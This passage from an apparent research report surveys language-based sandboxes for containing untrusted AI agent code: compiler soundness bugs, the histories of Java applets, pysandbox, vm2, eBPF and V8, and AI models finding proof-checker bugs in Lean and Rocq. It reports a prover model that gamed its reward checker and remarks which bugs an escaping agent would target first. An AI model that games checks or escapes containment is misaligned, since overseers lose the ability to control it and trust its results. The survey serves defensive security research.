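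| What the bug did | 320 fixed bugs, 2021 study | 156 new bugs, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct program | 163 (51%) | 104 (67%) |
| Crashed the compiler | 79 (25%) | 30 (19%) |
| Produced a program that behaved wrongly when run | 53 (17%) | 22 (14%) |
| Gave a misleading message | 18 (6%) | – |
| Made compilation very slow | 7 (2%) | – |

The third row includes the soundness bugs. In the 2021 study, it also covers cases in which the compiler accepted a valid program but connected it to the wrong method, so fewer than 17% may have been soundness bugs. In the 2022 study, all 22 bugs in that row were soundness bugs: 19 in Groovy, 3 in Kotlin and none in Java. The researchers concentrated on Groovy and Kotlin, whose developers were easier to reach, so Java's compiler may still have soundness bugs.

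We can't infer from either percentage how many soundness bugs remain. The 2021 sample contains only bugs that someone noticed, reported and fixed, so it leaves out long-running problems that developers have yet to fix. Programmers also have an obvious reason to complain when a compiler rejects their correct code, but may never notice when it accepts faulty code. The 2022 percentage depends partly on how much effort the researchers put into each kind of test.

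Most of the bugs in the 2021 sample came from ordinary programming mistakes. The study attributed 204 to faulty logic, such as a missing case, and 67 to faulty algorithms. Another 36 were design errors, in which the compiler worked as its developers intended but the intended behavior was wrong. Kotlin, for instance, used to assume that if a value was equal to an object of some type, it must have that type too. This was unsound because programmers can redefine equality. All the soundness bugs in the 2022 study were implementation errors, as expected from a method that inserts a simple type error and checks whether the compiler misses it.

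New compiler code seems especially risky. Kotlin was the youngest of the four languages, and 22 of the 53 bugs in the table's third row were in its compiler. Chaliasos and colleagues link this to missing checks in a less mature compiler. One of the Kotlin bugs that Hephaestus found entered the compiler in 2020, during a major rewrite of its type inference, and stayed there for a year before the researchers reported it. Scala's capture checking and safe mode are newer than any of the features in these studies.

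Ordinary testing can easily miss such bugs. The Groovy compiler's own tests already ran 82% of its lines of code, and 10,000 programs from Hephaestus raised this by only 0.06 percentage points. Yet Hephaestus found 113 bugs in that compiler. The faulty code had mostly run before, but not on the combinations of features that exposed the faults. Short programs can expose these bugs; the median test case in the 2021 sample had eight lines.

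By November 2023, Project Hephaestus had reported 262 bugs, including 11 in Scala, one of which the developers had fixed. Of the 262, 29 made programs behave wrongly when run. In the 2021 study, the median time from report to fix was 24 days across all four languages and 55 days for Scala, and 15% of the bugs took more than a year.

### Which soundness bugs give access to something?

A program that a compiler has wrongly accepted often fails visibly on the JVM. The common results in the 2021 study were errors when the JVM verified or linked the code, exceptions from bad casts or null values, and wrong answers. A hostile agent could use a crash to disrupt a service, but a program that stops before it reaches a protected file can't help the agent read that file.

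What the agent gains depends on which guarantee failed. If a bug in Rust or a miscompilation corrupts memory, the program may be able to reach anything in the same process, including passwords and capabilities. Turning a memory error into controlled access usually takes much more work, though.

A mistake in checking effects or capabilities can be easier to exploit because the agent doesn't need to corrupt memory or defeat the runtime. If the compiler wrongly accepts a function as pure, the function runs as usual, with no crash or error message to alert the developer.

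## How did earlier language-level sandboxes fare?

Programmers have relied on languages to contain untrusted code for decades, and for most of that time the attackers were people. One of the first attempts, a secure subset of Fortran described in a 1972 US Air Force report, failed because its builders overlooked the consequences of a single construct. Java was the first language-level sandbox tried on a large scale.

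### Java applets

Sun Microsystems released Java 1.0 in 1996, and at first people used it mostly for applets. Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025) describes how they worked. A browser downloaded the applet along with a web page and ran it on the visitor's computer. The applet could not read local files or print without the visitor's permission, and it could contact only the server it came from.

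Applets arrived as bytecode, the instructions that a Java compiler produces for the virtual machine. An attacker could write bytecode without using the compiler, so the virtual machine's bytecode verifier had to check it before the applet ran. Class loaders kept code from different sources apart and recorded where each piece came from. When an applet tried to open a file or a network connection, Java's library code called the Security Manager, which could block the operation.

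All of this ran in one process. Java relied on its type system, not on separate regions of memory, to keep applets away from the Security Manager. This made Java faster and easier to build into other software, but it also put the Security Manager in the same memory as the applets it restricted. Java kept a reference to the Security Manager in a private variable, and an attacker who cleared that variable turned off every check at once.

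### The flaws that researchers found in 1996

Within months of Java's arrival in browsers, *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reported many flaws in Netscape Navigator 2.0 and in HotJava, Sun's browser. Some were local mistakes. For example, an applet was supposed to contact only its own server, but the check relied on address information that the attacker could supply, so an applet could reach machines behind a company's firewall.

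The most serious flaw came from a mismatch between Java and its bytecode. Several security-critical classes depended on a language rule about how programs create objects, but the bytecode verifier did not enforce it. An applet could therefore create its own class loader and give two parts of a program different definitions of the same class. This broke type safety and, with it, the protection around the Security Manager. TACIT avoids this gap because its server compiles the agent's source code itself.

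Dean and his colleagues thought the design was at fault as well as the code. They judged the Security Manager by three traditional requirements for a component that controls access: the system must always consult it, nobody can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it is correct. It failed all three. If a library programmer forgot to call it, the operation went ahead. The class loader attack could change its private variables. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no formal definition of its type system or of what its programs meant.

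Java also had no identified trusted computing base. Nobody had listed the parts that had to be correct for it to be secure, which included the verifier, the interpreter, the libraries and, in HotJava, the browser itself. Dean and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding flaws in Java, but suspected competing systems would have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny.

### Ten years of Java exploits

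According to Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, Java was the leading route of attack for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, published in 2016 by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues from the institute and elsewhere, describes how the attacks worked. The researchers collected 87 public exploits for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013, tested each one, reduced it to its essential code and merged duplicates. This left 61 distinct exploits that worked, of which 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two disrupted the service.

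The researchers identified nine weaknesses that the exploits used, often in combination.

| Weakness | Exploits using it (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of internal classes that should be off limits | 32 |
| Loading of classes the code should not be able to load | 31 |
| Creation of new classes with full permissions | 31 |
| Access to hidden data and methods through reflection | 28 |
| Confused deputies | 22 |
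| Methods that behave differently depending on who calls them | 22 |
| Misuse of method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Flaws in rebuilding stored objects, or confusion between types | 9 |
| Execution of the attacker's code with full permissions | 7 |

A confused deputy is a trusted piece of code that an untrusted program tricks into using its authority. Java's main defence against this was to check the whole chain of callers whenever code asked for something sensitive, and to refuse the request if any caller lacked permission. But some library methods checked only the immediate caller, so an applet could avoid the permission check by getting a trusted class to make the call for it. Holzinger's group calculated that replacing a few of these methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits.

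Only four of the exploits confused one type with another. Most instead misused the large body of trusted library code around the type system. However, 52 of the original 87 exploits came from a single company, Security Explorations, so these proportions partly reflect where its researchers chose to look.

Vendors often patched a specific hole without fixing its cause, so attackers could replace the blocked step of an exploit with a similar one. With minor changes, an exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked on a later release of Java 8. The number of restricted packages, which contain internal classes that applets were not supposed to access, rose from 4 in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. Holzinger and colleagues considered this trend dangerous because untrusted code that obtained an object from one of these packages often faced no further check.

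### How Java's developers retired the sandbox

In 2021, Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal. *JEP 411* (2021), the OpenJDK proposal for this change, attributes part of the Security Manager's problem to Java's growth. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so its programmers could feasibly add a Security Manager check before each sensitive operation. Later versions had dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks, and a series of individually permitted operations could together do something that should not have been permitted.

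Security flaws were only one reason for the decision. Browsers had stopped supporting applets, and few developers used the Security Manager on servers. It slowed programs down, and to restrict one kind of access, developers had to work out every other permission the application needed, so many granted them all. OpenJDK recommended isolating the entire Java runtime with containers or virtual machines.

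Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025, under a later proposal, JEP 486. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* explains that the virtual machine now exits with an error if someone tries to enable it at startup. Java 26 removed the applet interface in March 2026, although Java 8 updates still support applets for the few organisations that need them. TACIT's Scala code runs on the same virtual machine, so its developers can't use the Security Manager as a backup for the compiler on current versions of Java.

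### pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried to add a sandbox to Python, which had not been designed for one. A programmer known as Tav had earlier challenged Python's developers to break a small sandbox of his, and they quickly did. Stinner still thought the idea was promising, and in June 2010 he released pysandbox, which ran untrusted code inside the ordinary Python interpreter and hid the features that seemed dangerous.

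People found the first escape from pysandbox three months later, and a second soon after Stinner fixed it. In a 2012 message to Python's developers, *Add a frozendict builtin type*, he acknowledged that pysandbox mostly worked by blocking a list of features, so anything he left off the list would be a vulnerability. The following year, participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in less than a day. One revealed the contents of files through Python's error messages, which quote the line of source code that caused the error.

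That flaw persuaded him to give up. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explained that he had blocked the normal ways of opening a file, but an unrelated feature could open one indirectly. The trusted code was in effect the whole core of Python, including more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere in it could let code escape the sandbox. The protections had also made the sandbox nearly useless. Code inside it could not perform basic operations such as deleting a dictionary entry, and Stinner thought it unsuitable for anything much more complex than arithmetic.

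The pysandbox repository has been archived since 2019, with a warning to run Python inside a sandbox and not the other way round.

When another programmer tried something similar in 2016, Stinner warned him that Python's text type alone depended on about 20,000 lines of C. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, argued that this number didn't matter because untrusted code can call only the 44 public text methods, not arbitrary lines of C. He said a method that returns only true or false can't expose a secret object, whatever it does internally. He allowed one exception, a memory error in the C code that let an attacker take control.

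D'Aprano and Stinner were worried about different kinds of bug. To prevent logical escapes, a developer mainly has to know what each method can return or do, so the size of the interface matters most. Memory errors can be anywhere in the code behind that interface. But even preventing logical escapes was harder than D'Aprano suggested. Stinner had needed only a few minutes to find that the text-formatting method could reveal information about other objects. This wasn't a full escape, but it showed that a method that returns only text can still expose more than its name implies.

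### vm2

vm2 is a library for Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Patrik Simek began it around 2014 so that an application could run untrusted JavaScript in its own process, without the delay of communicating with a separate one. The library places a proxy, a kind of stand-in object, around everything that passes between the application and the untrusted code. If the untrusted code ever obtains a real object from the application, it can usually work its way from there to the whole of Node.js.

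JavaScript offers many ways to escape a sandbox. In 2023, Singapore's national cybersecurity agency issued alerts about four escapes from vm2, a JavaScript sandbox library, reporting one on 10 April, two on 20 April and one on 19 May. Each flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code on the host machine. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023) counted eight security advisories for the library in a year, almost all for escapes.

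That July, Simek ended the project. He wrote that the growing complexity of Node.js had led to an escape so complicated that it seemed impossible to fix, and he recommended the isolated-vm library instead. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium told users in its *Warning* that two critical escapes would remain unpatched.

Simek revived vm2 in October 2025 without explaining why, according to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. Another critical escape followed in January 2026, because vm2 had filtered the input to only one of two versions of a JavaScript function inside the sandbox. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) records an escape from May that worked only on the newest version of Node.js. Another escape followed nine days later, through a flaw that dated back to much older versions of the library. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026), published in August, describes an escape made possible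 by an incomplete fix for an earlier one.

People could use AI models to search for such flaws by 2026, so that year's escapes are not reliable evidence of what human attackers can do alone. But the pattern was the same in 2023. The vm2 maintainers now warn in the documentation that researchers will probably find new escapes. They advise against using the library as the only defence and list alternatives that isolate the code more strongly.

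### The eBPF verifier

Linux has a static checker, the eBPF verifier, that resembles the ones in TACIT and ELBA more closely than any of these sandboxes do. eBPF lets users load small programs into the operating-system kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Before the kernel accepts a program, the verifier works through the paths the program could take, tracking whether each value is a number or a memory address and what range of numbers it could hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program will finish.

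An accepted program runs inside the operating-system kernel, usually as machine code, with no virtual machine to recheck its memory accesses. If the verifier miscalculates a range, the program may be able to overwrite kernel memory and take over the computer.

Linux began letting ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program in 2016. In December 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported that a number's value in the running program could differ from the value the verifier had calculated. In 2020, Manfred Paul exploited a different error in the verifier's range calculations at the Pwn2Own hacking contest and gained full control of an Ubuntu system from an ordinary account. He reported another such error the following year. All three were soundness bugs that gave the attacker control of the kernel.

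The second problem was in the processor, which guesses what a program will do next and begins doing it early. A wrong guess can take it past a bounds check that the program would have obeyed. The processor then discards the results, but leaves traces that reveal what it read. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits these traces, and one of the first demonstrations used eBPF to read kernel memory. The verifier had correctly analysed what the program would do, but its rules didn't cover what the processor might do by mistake. Linux's developers added defences to the verifier. In March 2022, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used eBPF in a new Spectre variant that got past the processors' own protections.

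By that spring, Linux refused eBPF programs from ordinary users by default, and distributions including Ubuntu and SUSE had applied the same restriction to existing releases. Few ordinary users needed the feature, so the distributions gave up little by restricting it. Administrators still use eBPF widely, but for them the verifier mostly catches mistakes by program authors who already control the machine, so a soundness bug matters much less.

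### Browsers and the V8 heap sandbox

Browsers dropped applets but still run JavaScript from every site a person visits, and their JavaScript engines have had serious bugs. Google's V8 team, which develops Chrome's engine, reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks over the previous three years had begun with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages. About 60% of those initial bugs were in V8.

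Chrome's designers had planned for this, and since its release in 2008 the browser has run V8 in processes with very limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over such a process can't read the user's files without a second exploit, against the browser's main process or the operating system. After Spectre, Google began putting different websites in separate processes so that one site's code would not share memory with another site's data.

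The V8 heap sandbox adds a barrier inside the process to address a problem that a safer programming language would not solve. V8 compiles JavaScript to machine code while the program runs, and many of its worst bugs are mistakes in reasoning about types during compilation. These mistakes can produce machine code that corrupts memory even if the compiler itself contains no memory error. V8's developers assume that such miscompilations will keep occurring.

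V8's sandbox is designed to limit what an attacker gains from a bug. V8 reserves a large region of address space, about a terabyte, and puts the objects that JavaScript can manipulate inside it. These objects refer to each other by their distance from the start of the region instead of by full memory address, so a corrupted reference still points inside the region. To refer to something outside, an object stores a position in a table, which is kept outside the region so that the attacker can't change it. Each table entry also records the type of object it refers to, which stops an attacker from passing off one type as another.

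V8's developers assume that the attacker can already read and change everything in the region, and test whether the attacker can corrupt anything beyond it. They reported a typical slowdown of about 1%. In April 2024, Google began paying researchers for ways to escape the heap sandbox, though the team acknowledged at the time that it was not yet a strong security boundary. It also doesn't protect data inside the region, so a web page's own secrets remain exposed to a bug in V8.

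### Why did browsers last?

Serious bugs have appeared in both V8, which is far larger than the part of Python that Stinner counted, and the eBPF verifier, which is small by comparison. The amount of trusted code therefore does not explain how these sandboxes fared. A smaller checker is easier to review and probably has fewer flaws, but an attacker needs only one flaw if there is no second layer of defense.

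The size of the interface explains more. Java's checks became unmanageable as its libraries grew, and Simek blamed the growth of Node.js for the end of vm2. The web has also gained many features, but the process that runs a page's JavaScript can reach the computer's files and devices only by sending requests to more privileged processes. Those processes can check a request without analyzing the JavaScript behind it.

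Designing for untrusted code from the start helps too, but it was not enough for Java or eBPF. pysandbox and vm2 had to find and block everything dangerous in an existing language, which is harder. WebAssembly avoids that task because its modules start with no access. Java also began with a strict sandbox, but it later added reflection, object serialization and method handles, which all gave attackers new ways around the sandbox, so even a design that starts out safe has to be secured again with each new feature.

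The clearest difference is that Chrome has a second barrier, so an attacker who finds a flaw in V8 usually needs others as well. A single flaw in Java's sandbox could let an attacker do everything the user could do, and one in the eBPF verifier could give them control of the whole machine. pysandbox and vm2 likewise left the application exposed unless its developers had added a sandbox of their own. Chrome's extra barriers make attacks harder, but attackers have still combined enough flaws to succeed. Google also has a large security team, pays for bug reports and can update most users within days, and browser makers could abandon applets far more easily than JavaScript. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how much of Chrome's survival is due to its design and how much to these advantages.

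TACIT and ELBA share some of the features that helped, such as being designed for untrusted code. But like Java, they keep the trusted library in the same process as the untrusted code and rely on types to separate the two. Java's history suggests that the library deserves as much scrutiny as the type rules. Java let developers of trusted code vouch explicitly for an operation, much as `@assumeSafe` does in Scala. Encouragingly, only four of the 61 exploits in the Holzinger study abused code that did this, while more than 20 abused methods that granted extra access implicitly, based on the caller. A reviewer can search a library for every use of `@assumeSafe`, but has no similar way to find access that a method grants by accident.

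## Have AI models found soundness bugs in type checkers?

People found nearly all the flaws described so far. In 2026, AI models began finding soundness bugs too. The clearest cases are in proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

### Why proof checkers are the closest public test

Lean and Rocq treat a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. For example, a proof that every whole number has a larger prime is a program that takes a whole number and returns a larger prime, along with evidence that it is prime. False is a type with no values. If a checker accepts a program of that type that makes no extra assumptions, the checker has a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative project in Lean, distinguishes this from the harmless case of proving False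 from contradictory assumptions.

A proof checker that accepts a proof of False clearly has a bug, but failures of ordinary compilers are more open to argument. In *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026) examined 30 reports that the Rust compiler had accepted code it should have rejected. In 17 of them, the only consequence was that the compiler treated similar programs differently. In one report, the compiler accepted an empty array where it would have rejected the same array with one element. An empty array holds no references that could go wrong, and Rust's developers had not confirmed that this was a bug.

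Proof checkers are also a hard target. Lean's front end translates what the user writes into a simpler core language, and the kernel then checks the result independently. The front end is much larger than the kernel, but an error there normally can't get a false theorem accepted because the kernel would reject the proof.

Before 2026, soundness bugs in proof checkers were rare (about one a year in Rocq) and did little damage. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, told Carneiro in 2016 that as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false (*Talk on Formal Verification*). In an Isabelle mailing-list thread with Schmalz, Paulson also wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms, but none by a soundness bug.

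That record comes from users who wanted their theorems to be true. It doesn't show how many bugs a determined attacker would have found.

### Claude Opus 4.6 against four checkers

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for soundness bugs in Rocq, Lean's official kernel, and two independent checkers for Lean proofs, nanoda and lean4lean. The model succeeded if it got one of them to accept a proof of False. The search used about 72 hours of compute, and experts gave the model hints.

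It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean. It produced none in Lean's official kernel.

At the earlier rate of about one a year, seven soundness bugs in Rocq would have taken about seven years to appear. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the earlier bugs surfaced without a concentrated search of this kind. A team of experts who spent several days trying to break Rocq might also have exceeded that rate. But anyone can confirm that the affected version of the checker accepts the proofs by running it.

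Experts steered the search, so the experiment doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would have found alone. The model also dismissed as harmless some bugs that experts later exploited, so its count of proofs understates the number of flaws it found. It was better at spotting flaws than at recognising how they could be exploited, and an agent working without those experts would have discarded some of its best leads.

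The result for Lean's official kernel looked reassuring at the time. Four months later, Lean's developers were issuing one repair after another.

### The Lean kernel bugs of July and August

The table lists the kernel bugs that people found with the help of AI models that summer, and one bug in the Lean runtime that also led to a proof of False. A dash means Lean's release notes give only the date of the release that contained the fix.

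| Fix released (2026) | What was wrong | Who found it | Role of AI | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel allowed undefined variables in one kind of declaration | Patrick Hulin | Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
| 28 July | The kernel left some arguments unchecked in a complicated kind of data type | Ramana Kumar; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | Kumar produced his false proof with AI assistance | 1 hour |
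| 21 August | The result of an equality test could depend on earlier tests | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI | Selsam used internal models; an agent then produced two exploits | – |
| 21 August | The kernel could wrongly decide that a term was not a proposition | Selsam | Internal models, which also generated an exploit | – |
| 21 August | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Selsam | Internal models | – |

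In Hulin's bug, the kernel rejected undefined variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from the rest of a program. Exploiting it required a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can create new declarations. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious one already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, which rechecks a proof outside the author's process.

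### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did get past comparator. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture was false. The proof had no gaps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on a discussion site.

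The bug involved inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared during this step, and the kernel never checked what the programmer had put there.

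Lean's front end does check that argument, so writing the definition as ordinary source code would have produced an error. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel could avoid that check. The Lean team described the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model he used had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that several people were finding such bugs at once because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

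According to the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug playfully to launch a company and was not trying to deceive anyone for long. The company uses a rival, formally verified proof checker that he co-wrote. The post also points out that anyone who reviewed his proof, including an AI model, could see the cheat.

It is unclear how much of the work the model did. Lean credits Kumar with the discovery, and "AI assistance" could mean anything from finding the flaw and building the proof to helping write up Kumar's idea. The case is better evidence that a person with a current model can break a well-tested kernel than that a model can do so alone.

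After the Collatz bug, Lean's developers reviewed and strengthened the kernel more widely. The notes that Lean (2026) published on 10 August list three further soundness bugs and one possible one. One of the three bugs affected anyone who used comparator without also running a separate checker such as nanoda. The notes don't record whether AI models helped find any of these.

### OpenAI's three reports

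Eleven days later, the developers released fixes for three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

The most unusual flaw was in how the kernel cached its results. To check a proof, the kernel must often test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. It could therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored each success by grouping the expressions it had found equal. Once the first two tests had succeeded, A and C were in the same group, so the kernel accepted them as equal.

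None of those answers is wrong in itself, but the same test could fail at one point in a proof and succeed at another, and other parts of the kernel relied on consistent answers. An author could build an input that made the kernel generate a data-type rule that disagreed with the rule's own type, then derive False from the disagreement. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits from this issue (Lean, 2026).

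The second flaw was in how the kernel checked whether a term was a proposition, which matters because Lean restricts what a program may extract from a proof. If the kernel could not fully work out the term's type, it treated the term as ordinary data instead of rejecting it, and so skipped the restriction. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof. The developers then found the same faulty check in another part of the kernel and fixed that too.

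The third flaw was in Lean's runtime rather than its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it knows when to free the object's memory. The count was a 32-bit number, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push it past its maximum. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using. Stinner worried about this kind of memory error in Python. In Lean, the published consequence was a proof of False, and the notes do not mention anyone taking control of the process.

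Together, the three reports are stronger evidence about AI models than the Collatz case. They cover different parts of the system, and one required understanding how two correct decisions could combine to cause a failure. They also came from unreleased OpenAI models. The company had plenty of computing power, and Selsam, who worked there, knew what to look for. It is unclear how closely he directed the models, so the reports don't show what an agent would do without an expert.

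At least some of the bugs found that summer were probably already in the kernel in March, which would mean that Opus 4.6 missed them and that Stérin's null result is weaker evidence of the kernel's soundness. Later models may simply have been better, but people had also spent more effort on Lean by then, and nobody ran the same search with both generations of model.

### A mismatch outside the kernel

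In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's staff came across the flaw behind it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. They stress that the flaw was not in the kernel.

The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which the kernel uses in proofs, and a faster compiled version, which runs when someone executes the program. For an enormous starting position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled version returned the whole original text. Normally this mismatch would only produce a wrong answer. But Lean's optional `native_decide` feature lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so someone could use it to prove that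 the same text was both empty and not empty.

Lean's developers had a fix for the underlying memory error ready about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within roughly three hours. They corrected the remaining mismatch between the definitions after five days.

A reader who knows to check can detect this sort of proof, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list would include the compiler. The example is still relevant to TACIT and ELBA because their guarantees always depend on whatever runs the code after the type check.

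### Did any of this affect an honest proof?

There is no sign that it did. The 22 July and Collatz bugs required a metaprogram written to mislead the kernel. According to the notes on a later release (Lean, 2026), all three of Selsam's bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, and they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only compile their own code. Paulson declined to gloat about the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

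This makes the bugs much less alarming for mathematics than the headlines about Collatz suggested. A checker that fails only against hostile authors is less reassuring for containment, because the developer installed it to guard against those authors.

### Cheating by models trained on Lean

Everyone in the cases above was looking for bugs or, like Kumar, knew that the proof was false. Models can also come across such bugs while learning to prove theorems.

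Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model is rewarded if the proof passes. A proof that passes because of a flaw in the checker earns the same reward as a valid one, so training can make the model more likely to use the flaw again. Researchers call this reward hacking. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that AI systems in training sometimes cheat by exploiting bugs in the implementation.

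Older versions of Lean had a bug that training could have rewarded in this way. A command that searches for a useful theorem sometimes reported success even though the kernel had never checked a finished proof, and Lean's usual warning about an incomplete proof did not appear. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a review of errors in tests of AI provers, lists this bug among the loopholes that can invalidate a test's results. The bug was in Lean's front end, and version 4.20.0 no longer has it.

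*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the proof pass rate jumped about 80 steps into training because the model had learned to cheat. The system checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem still had its original wording, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model added commands and definitions that made the theorem easy to prove or meaningless.

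The researchers wrote a stricter checker that looked for such tricks, went back to step 80 and resumed training with it. They then gave both versions of the model the same 1,024 problems.

| Check | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
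| The file also contains no known trick | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model looked almost perfect under the original checks, but more than 700 of its 999 accepted proofs used a trick. The repair greatly reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. Of the second model's 702 proofs that passed the original checks, 203 still failed the strict check.

Neither loophole was a soundness bug in the kernel. The search command let an unfinished proof bypass the kernel, and Meituan's system let the model change what the kernel had to check. Both are ways around the checker, like the shell commands and permitted services described earlier. But Meituan's results show that a model can learn such a method without being asked, simply because the method is rewarded.

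A kernel bug could enter training in the same way, and one may already have. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that some of the bugs OpenAI reported surfaced during reward hacking rather than a deliberate search. Lean's notes attribute Selsam's three to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. As late as December 2025, Rute (2025), a regular contributor to Lean's discussion forum, wrote that AI had rarely exploited Lean's quirks.

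### Rust, Scala and Haskell

There seems to be no public case of an AI model finding a soundness bug in the type checker of Rust, Scala or Haskell. People have used frontier models to attack TACIT in hacking exercises, but the results are not public. The closest evidence is about the code on either side of the type checker.

A type checker has to trust some libraries. Many Rust packages, for example, wrap older C or C++ libraries, whose memory use the Rust compiler can't check. The wrapper's author must express the older library's rules, such as which call frees a piece of memory, in Rust's types. If the types are too permissive, a program written entirely in safe Rust can compile and still corrupt memory.

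*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) tested how well agents find such flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, audited a widely used wrapper several times with different amounts of guidance. The agents read the code, wrote programs to demonstrate the flaws, and could run tools that detect memory errors. They filed 838 findings at a total cost of $87. A separate model rated only one finding false, but many were duplicates. The findings covered 86 distinct defects, 51 of which were not already public.

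Without guidance, both models found memory errors that nobody had reported. They were less thorough about other kinds of flaws, and mostly looked for those only when the instructions named them. They also tended to stop early and seldom gathered proof unless told to. With full instructions, the cheaper model found about as many unknown defects as the more expensive one (over three audits each, one found 26 and the other 25), at about a quarter of the cost per defect.

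Momeu and Sen then audited 19 popular packages and found 213 bugs that could cause undefined behaviour, after which the language no longer guarantees anything about the program. They reported 78 of the bugs, and the maintainers had fixed 24 by the time of the paper.

These bugs are outside Rust's type checker, but they can have the same effect as bugs in it, because the compiler can accept a contained program that does something its types rule out. A bug in TACIT's library could get past the Scala compiler in the same way, though the library is far smaller than most of the packages in the study. Even so, the results suggest that an agent trying to escape should look for bugs in the library before it tries the type rules.

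AI agents have also searched for bugs in the part of the compiler that runs after the type checker and produces machine code. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer who had worked on compilers for a decade describes running AI agents on LLVM for an afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, many of them miscompilations and at least one of them serious, but people still had to confirm them. Rust programs pass through LLVM, so some of these bugs might affect code that the Rust compiler had checked correctly.

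The Rust type checker has had plenty of bugs for a model to find. Of the 30 reports from January 2022 to September 2025 that Sim and colleagues studied, 11 involved flaws that could lead to memory errors. Four of those 11 were still present in version 1.93.0 of the compiler, and one of the four was a new report of issue 25860, the bug from 2015. Most of the bugs were as old as the feature they affected. The automatic testing tools that earlier researchers had evaluated had found crashes in the compiler but no soundness bugs. Soundness bugs are harder to detect than crashes because a tool needs some way to determine that the compiler should have rejected the program.

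### How far the evidence from proof checkers carries over

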